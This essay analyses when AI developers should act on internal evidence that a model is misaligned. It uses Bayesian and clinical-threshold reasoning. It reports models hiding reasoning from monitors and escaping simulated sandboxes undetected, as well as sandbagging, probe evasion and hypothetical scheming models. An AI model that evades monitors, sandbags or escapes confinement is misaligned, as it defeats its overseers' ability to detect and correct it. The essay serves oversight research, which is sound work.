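
Under the definition, a misaligned computation also "need not be observable", so a model that schemes within a single step of calculation is misaligned even if its output looks harmless. Anthropic therefore accepts that a model can contain something objectionable even if it has said and done nothing wrong.

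The second condition excludes ideas that a model represents but that could not affect its output. The first one would clear a model that represents cruelty in order to refuse a cruel request. But applying it requires a full understanding of the computation, which, according to the definition, might take interpretability tools that don't exist yet. No current reading of a "toxic persona" feature comes close to that level of understanding. The definition also covers only one computation at a time, so an auditor would need evidence from many contexts before calling the result a lasting value.

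This definition of misalignment does not specify how strong internal evidence must be before a developer acts on it, or whether the developer should respond by retraining the model, testing it further or delaying its release. Anthropic distinguishes "known" misalignment, which it has reason to think likely exists, from unknown misalignment. A well-supported internal finding could presumably move a problem from unknown to known, but the developer would still have to decide how to respond.

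Mowshowitz likes the definition but suggests two changes. The first would replace "constitution" with a broader phrase that also covers other companies' model specifications, the documents that set out how their models should behave. The second would require that the reasonable person find the computation unjustified after reflection, since a model might sometimes have good reason to break a rule. This would help protect models from hasty correction. For example, a reading labeled "deception" might come from a model keeping a surprise party secret for a user, which few people would object to on reflection.

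### Why reliance on internals is growing

Developers have so far depended mainly on what models write. It is now common to have one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning, and to block anything dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in December 2026 that such monitoring is getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude from AISI's tests of new models that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

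*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

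In another experiment, AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can do, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of its runs in which the model refused to try, even though AISI tested a version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The experiment measures what models can do when told to escape, so it does not show how often they would do so unprompted.

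The day after AISI published its findings, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted toward work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Its main concerns now include detecting misalignment that a model does not put into words and tracing unwanted behavior to its causes. One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what models are doing. Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models write down less of their thinking, developers have to look for the rest in the activations.

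As models need less written reasoning to make decisions, auditors should more often find considerations in a model's activations that appear nowhere in its text. A model that once needed a page of reasoning to weigh a user's interests against an instruction may come to do it without writing any. The absence of those considerations from its text would not be a sign that the model was hiding them.

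The need for methods that examine a model's internals is growing faster than confidence in them. In *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report, AISI called these methods "a promising backstop" but judged them too immature to make up for losses of oversight elsewhere. Some commercial systems had begun to use simple probes, but more advanced techniques were still experimental.

One obstacle is the compute required. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation it explains. Sampling 50 activations from each of the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's search would produce about 12 trillion tokens of explanation, and someone would still have to check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token even in a single transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Probes take little enough compute to run on every conversation, so developers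 will probably use them for routine monitoring and save the autoencoders for transcripts that already look suspicious. Both methods could miss a value that no one has built a probe for if the model's transcripts all look normal.

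## Weighing a wrong correction against a missed danger

Auditors who look inside a model can report a hostile value that isn't there or miss a real one. A developer usually has to act before knowing whether the auditors have made either mistake. Doctors also have to treat some patients without a certain diagnosis, and since the 1970s medical researchers have studied how probable a disease should be before treatment makes sense. To use their method on a model, a developer needs to estimate how likely the model is to have the hostile value and how much harm each mistake would do.

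### What one flag means

The numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a value found only in a model's internals. Suppose 1 model in 100 has a disposition to sabotage its users' work. A detector flags 90% of the models that have the disposition and 5% of the clean ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged model has it, written D:

P(D | flag) = P(flag | D) × P(D) / P(flag)

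The bottom of the fraction counts correct flags and false ones together, so

P(D | flag) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

Suppose 100 of 10,000 models have the disposition to sabotage. The detector flags 90 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 clean models. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15%, would sabotage anyone.

The strength of a flag depends on the ratio between the two rates, here 0.90/0.05 = 18. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes this point about tests in which people try to provoke a model into harmful output. If a method succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, its success carries no information about whether a model is dangerous. A company that reports only how many planted aims its detector caught leaves out the false alarm rate, which readers also need to judge a flag.

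A second test can help a lot. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, it flags 81 of the 90 saboteurs and about 25 of the 495 clean models. A model that both tests flag then has a 77% chance of having the disposition.

That improvement depends on the two tests making independent errors. If the second test makes the same errors as the first, it flags the same 585 models and the probability stays at 15%. If it repeats half of the first test's false positives, perhaps because both tests respond to any discussion of sabotage, the probability rises only to about 25%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide,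 in which case nine of the safeguards add nothing.

### Searching for many traits at once

An auditor seldom looks for only one trait. If a model has none of 100 bad traits, and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

An audit of this kind would falsely report at least one trait in nearly every clean model, and five on average. A developer who hears that an audit found "hostility toward users" therefore needs to know how many other traits the auditors searched for.

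The auditors could lower the false-alarm rate of each test to 0.05%, which would bring the chance of any false alarm down to about 5%. But the stricter cutoff would miss more real cases. If it caught only 40% of them, a flag for a trait that 1 model in 100 has would be right 89% of the time, and 60% of the models with that trait would pass.

The number of traits may also understate how many tests an auditor has run. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that the chance of finding a spurious explanation grows with the number and complexity of the explanations considered. An auditor who tries several layers, prompts and labels for each trait has run many more than 100 tests. Psychologists responded to a similar problem by registering their hypotheses before collecting data. Auditors could register their traits and cutoffs in the same way, and treat anything else they notice as a hypothesis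 to test on new data.

### When to act on a reading that is probably wrong

Let p be the probability that the value is real. Call the cost of a wrong edit C, and the loss from leaving a real value in place L. A developer who corrects the model is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. A developer who leaves it alone expects to lose pL. Correcting is better when

(1 − p)C < pL

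Adding pC to both sides gives C < p(C + L), so the developer should correct when

p > C / (C + L)

In *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, Böttcher and Felder (2025) give the same threshold for treating a patient. Their version uses the harm of treating a healthy person in place of C and the benefit of treating a sick one in place of L.

If L is 20 times C, the threshold for correction is 1/21, or about 5%. In the example, a model flagged once has a 15% chance of being a saboteur, so the developer should correct it even though the correction is probably a mistake. Editing all 585 flagged models would result in 495 wrong edits and a total harm of 495C, while leaving them alone would miss 90 saboteurs, for a total harm of 90 × 20C = 1,800C.

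Doctors accept this reasoning when a disease is dangerous and its treatment is mild. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* explains that in countries where malaria is common, a fever alone justifies treating a child if no test is available. Malaria can kill, and the medicine is effective and fairly cheap.

L should account for the chance that a model never acts on a disposition it has. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a predisposition from the event it may lead to. A patient who has had a blood clot is at risk of another, but many such patients never have one. Likewise, a model may have a disposition but never meet the conditions that trigger it. If acting on the disposition would cause harm of 200C and there is a 10% chance that the model ever does so, then L is 20C. Setting L at 200C would assume that every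 model with the disposition will act on it.

### Problems with the threshold

The rule may justify endless editing. An audit of 100 traits will usually produce several flags, and if each one crosses a 5% threshold, the developer makes several edits to a model that may need none. The next audit may then flag something else. One wrong edit does much less harm than missing a dangerous value, but 20 wrong edits do as much harm, or more if they interfere with one another.

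The rule partly prevents endless editing, because a flag justifies a correction only if the resulting probability that the model has the trait crosses the threshold. Endless editing comes from treating every conceivable bad trait as fairly common. If only 1 model in 1,000 has a certain trait, a flag raises the probability to 1.8%, and the developer should leave the model alone. With these error rates, a flag raises the probability past the threshold only for traits that at least 1 model in about 360 has.

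South Korea's experience with thyroid cancer shows how hard it is to avoid both unnecessary treatment and missed danger. Cheap ultrasound scans greatly increased diagnoses, mostly of small tumors. According to *Role of breast cancer screening in the overdiagnosis of thyroid cancer*, more patients had surgery, which sometimes causes complications, while the death rate stayed at about 0.5 per 100,000. Diagnoses then fell sharply between 2013 and 2015. But *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* reports that deaths among thyroid cancer patients rose after 2013, and raises the question of whether doctors had begun to overlook high-risk cases. The number of tumors found was a poor guide to whether screening was saving lives. A developer likewise has to judge a program of corrections by whether the corrected models do less harm, not by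 how many values it removes.

#### Guessed numbers

The answer can change completely with the estimates, and a developer has little basis for choosing them. Kaur notes that the base rates of some catastrophic harms are disputed and largely unmeasured. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors were too few to estimate how accurately anyone can detect sandbagging. Even in medicine, where there are millions of patients, *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no agreement on how to set the threshold, which varies with how ill the patient is and how much weight each person gives to the risks.

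The table shows the probability after one flag from the same detector, and whether a developer should correct the model under three estimates of L.

| Share of models with the disposition | Probability after one flag | L = 2C (threshold 33%) | L = 20C (threshold 5%) | L = 1,000C (threshold 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 67% | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | Leave | Correct | Correct |
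| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | Leave | Leave | Correct |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Leave | Leave | Correct |

A developer should be suspicious of the last column, because a large enough imagined loss justifies editing every model, flagged or not. If 1 model in 100 has the disposition, the detector misses 10 saboteurs among the 9,415 models it passes, so a model that passes still has a 0.106% chance of being one. That is just above the 0.1% threshold, so the developer should edit every model whatever the detector reports, and the argument for editing no longer really depends on internal evidence.

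A developer can still learn from rough numbers by checking how far off an estimate would have to be to reverse the decision. In the original example, editing is still the better choice unless a wrong edit is more than about 3.6 times as bad as the developer estimated. People can then debate whether it could be that bad.

#### Costs that are easy to leave out

There are reasons to think it might. Edits can damage good traits along with bad ones, sometimes in ways that standard tests miss. They also don't always work. Let e be the share of the loss that an edit prevents, and K any cost that it imposes whether or not the value is real. The threshold becomes

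(C + K) / (C + eL)

If L is 20C and there is no extra cost, the threshold is 9% for an edit that prevents half the loss and 33% for one that prevents a tenth. A single flag no longer justifies the weaker edit. Djulbegovic and colleagues' medical threshold rises in the same way when a treatment only partly works.

An accurate warning may lead to an intervention that makes things worse. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) tested interventions that began whenever a predictor flagged an AI agent as likely to fail. The agent, built on the small model Qwen-3-8B, succeeded on 57% of a set of questions when left alone. The best of six cutoffs for intervening lowered this to 54%, because interrupting the agent spoiled too many attempts that would have succeeded. These interventions happened during a task and did not change the model's weights,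 but the same risk applies to edits that do, so a developer has to measure what an edit does to clean models before deciding how readily to use it.

Correcting a model by training it against a misalignment detector can also make the detector unreliable. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a hypothetical developer whose training methods produce a misaligned model 90% of the time, and a test that correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards each model that fails and trains a new one by another method, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains against the test, and a tiny change is enough to make a misaligned model pass, the chance probably stays near 10%. Discarding models keeps the test reliable, but the developer would need to train between five and six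 models on average, and the calculation assumes that the methods succeed or fail independently.

Experiments from 2026 suggest that developers can often avoid losing the detector. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, models quickly learned to evade fixed probes, but after training against continually updated probes, a new one could still detect the trait. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that refitting a probe restored its accuracy in most settings. The original probe mostly kept working if training could not lower its score directly by adjusting the activations. But refitting requires labeled examples. The harmfulness probes used 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers, and no such examples are available for a value found only in a model's internals.

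If the model has moral status, an edit may also wrong it, and this harm belongs in K because it arises even when the reading is correct. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that editing a model is a wrong as serious as 50 mistaken edits. Then K is 5C, the threshold rises to 6/21, or 29%, and one flag isn't enough to justify the edit.

### Dangers that appear only once

People worried about catastrophe have a strong reply to this caution. A capable model might wait to act on a hostile value until it could succeed, and its first visible misconduct might leave nobody able to correct it. In that case, a developer who insisted on seeing bad behavior before correcting the model would be too late to prevent the disaster.

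In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith separates the claim that people must get some decisive moment right the first time from the claim that they can't learn enough beforehand from similar situations with lower stakes. The danger of waiting depends heavily on the second claim. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* argues that there may be only one chance, but also quotes several people who doubt it. They argue that models may start to deceive before they are good at it, and that developers may catch and study some of these attempts.

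Both sides could be right about different models. A clumsy model will probably reveal its bad values through its behavior, while a very capable one may not. For the capable model, the reply does show that developers shouldn't always have to wait for misconduct. But it is at least as strong a reason to keep a suspect model out of any position where a single act would be irreversible as it is to edit the model. A developer who edits the model, sees the reading fall and then releases it still has only one chance to get it right, and is relying on a detector that may no longer work.

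### Testing again before acting

So far the developer has had only two choices, correcting the model or leaving it alone. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added a third option for doctors, running another test. It replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor should do nothing below the lower threshold, treat at once above the upper one, and run the test only between them.

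Take a model that one test has flagged, so that p is about 0.15, with L at 20C. If the developer edits it now, the expected cost is 0.85C. If the developer runs a second, independent test and edits only when it is positive, there are two ways to go wrong:

- The model has the disposition and the test misses it: 0.154 × 0.10 × 20C ≈ 0.31C
- The model is clean and the test flags it: 0.846 × 0.05 × C ≈ 0.04C

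The total is 0.35C, so the second test is worth about 0.5C. The developer should run it if the loss from running it is less than half the loss from a wrong edit.

By Böttcher and Felder's formulas, a free test with these error rates is worth running when p is between about 0.3% and 32%. If the test costs 0.2C, the range shrinks to between 1.4% and 25%. If two independent tests have flagged a model, p is 77%, far above either range. Even a negative result from a third test of the same quality would lower p only to 26%, still well over the 5% threshold, so the developer would edit the model whatever the result. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* likewise advises doctors to skip a test if even a negative result would leave the patient above the treatment threshold. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues,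 2021) explains the general principle that new information is worth the losses it prevents by making a wrong decision less likely.

Waiting increases the expected loss if people are already using the model. Suppose the expected loss from a real saboteur grows by 1% of L per week. At a 15% probability that the model is one, waiting adds 0.03C a week, so a test that takes more than about 16 weeks loses its advantage. The calculation changes if the harm could come all at once, so a developer who suspects something severe should restrict the model before testing it.

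Running the model on additional ordinary prompts is a good way to rule out common misbehavior but not rare misbehavior. Kaur compares two hypotheses about how often the model misbehaves, with one rate twice the other. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, 458 harmless answers in a row cut the odds of the higher rate against the lower one by a factor of ten. If it is 1 in 1,000, 520 harmless answers cut those odds by only about a quarter. With a limit of 100,000 prompts, harmless answers alone can't halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000.

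A test that sharply separates dangerous models from safe ones is much more efficient. Kaur calculates that if a procedure brings out the harm in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure to bring it out is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers in the 1-in-1,000 case. An auditor with a suspicious reading should therefore focus mostly on working out what might trigger the value, then build situations that contain the trigger.

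### Choosing a response that can be undone

The 5% threshold is based on the assumption that editing the model is the only way to prevent the loss. Developers have other responses, and most are easier to reverse.

| Response | How to undo it | Main cost if the reading is wrong | What remains if it is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Nothing to undo | Researchers' time | The full danger, if the model is in use |
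| Delay release | Release the model | Users go without it for longer | Risk to staff who use it internally |
| Restrict use | Restore its access | Some useful work doesn't get done | Harm through the access it still has |
| Steer temporarily | Switch the steering off | Worse answers while it is on | The disposition, still in the weights |
| Retrain | Restore the saved weights | Side effects, and perhaps a weaker detector | Whatever the training failed to remove |

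A developer who keeps the old weights can undo retraining, but someone first has to notice that it was a mistake. Nothing would reveal the mistake if the value had never affected the model's behavior. A delay or restriction doesn't have this problem, because people who want to use the model keep asking when it will end.

Each response does a different amount of harm, so each has its own threshold. With L at 20C, a restriction that does 0.2C of harm and prevents nearly all the loss makes sense at a probability of 1%. The restriction also raises the threshold for retraining. If it prevents 90% of the loss, an edit can prevent only the remaining 2C, and the threshold for the edit rises from 5% to 33%. A single flag then justifies the restriction and further testing but not the edit, while two independent flags would justify all three.

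This argument is weaker when the restriction makes the model much less useful. A company can keep a new model from controlling its servers for a month and lose little, but a permanent ban on writing code might make the model worthless. The company may then lose less by editing the model. The edit may also be so small that it needs hardly any evidence to justify it, like the training on a single correct example that removed sandbagging in the game Taylor and colleagues ran. For now, they recommend that developers use such training to remove potential sandbagging.

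Delaying a release usually requires the agreement of people who have never studied the detector. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues in *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* that a reading of a model's internals is unlikely to persuade them to do anything drastic, though it could change what employees who find it convincing do and slightly increase support for precautions. So the measures that suit a severe but unconfirmed danger can be the hardest to get approved. A small team can often edit the model without asking anyone, but that is a poor reason to prefer the edit.

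### Severe dispositions and disliked ones

Suppose an auditor finds signs that a model would sabotage safety research, and the developer puts L at 1,000C. Almost any probability of sabotage then justifies some precautions, and after two independent flags the probability is 77%. An edit that works half the time would still leave an expected loss of 0.77 × 0.5 × 1,000C, or about 380C. The developer should therefore keep the model restricted after editing it, and may do better to abandon it and train another from cleaner data. Because the potential loss is so large, the developer should require considerable evidence before lifting any precautions.

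Now suppose the trait is a taste for sarcasm that the model has never shown, and L is half of C. The threshold is then 67%, so a single flag that puts the probability at 15% is far too weak to justify a correction. Even a second test is worth only about 0.03C. The developer should wait for users to complain. Sarcasm does its harm gradually and can be corrected later, so the reply about dangers that appear only once doesn't apply.

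A developer who dislikes a trait may describe it as a danger. If the model seems inclined to criticize its maker, the company might count every lost sale toward L and reach a low threshold. But users who want candid answers lose something when the company removes the criticism, even if the reading was accurate. That loss belongs in K. Once K is greater than eL, the threshold exceeds 100%, and no amount of evidence that the model has the trait would justify removing it.
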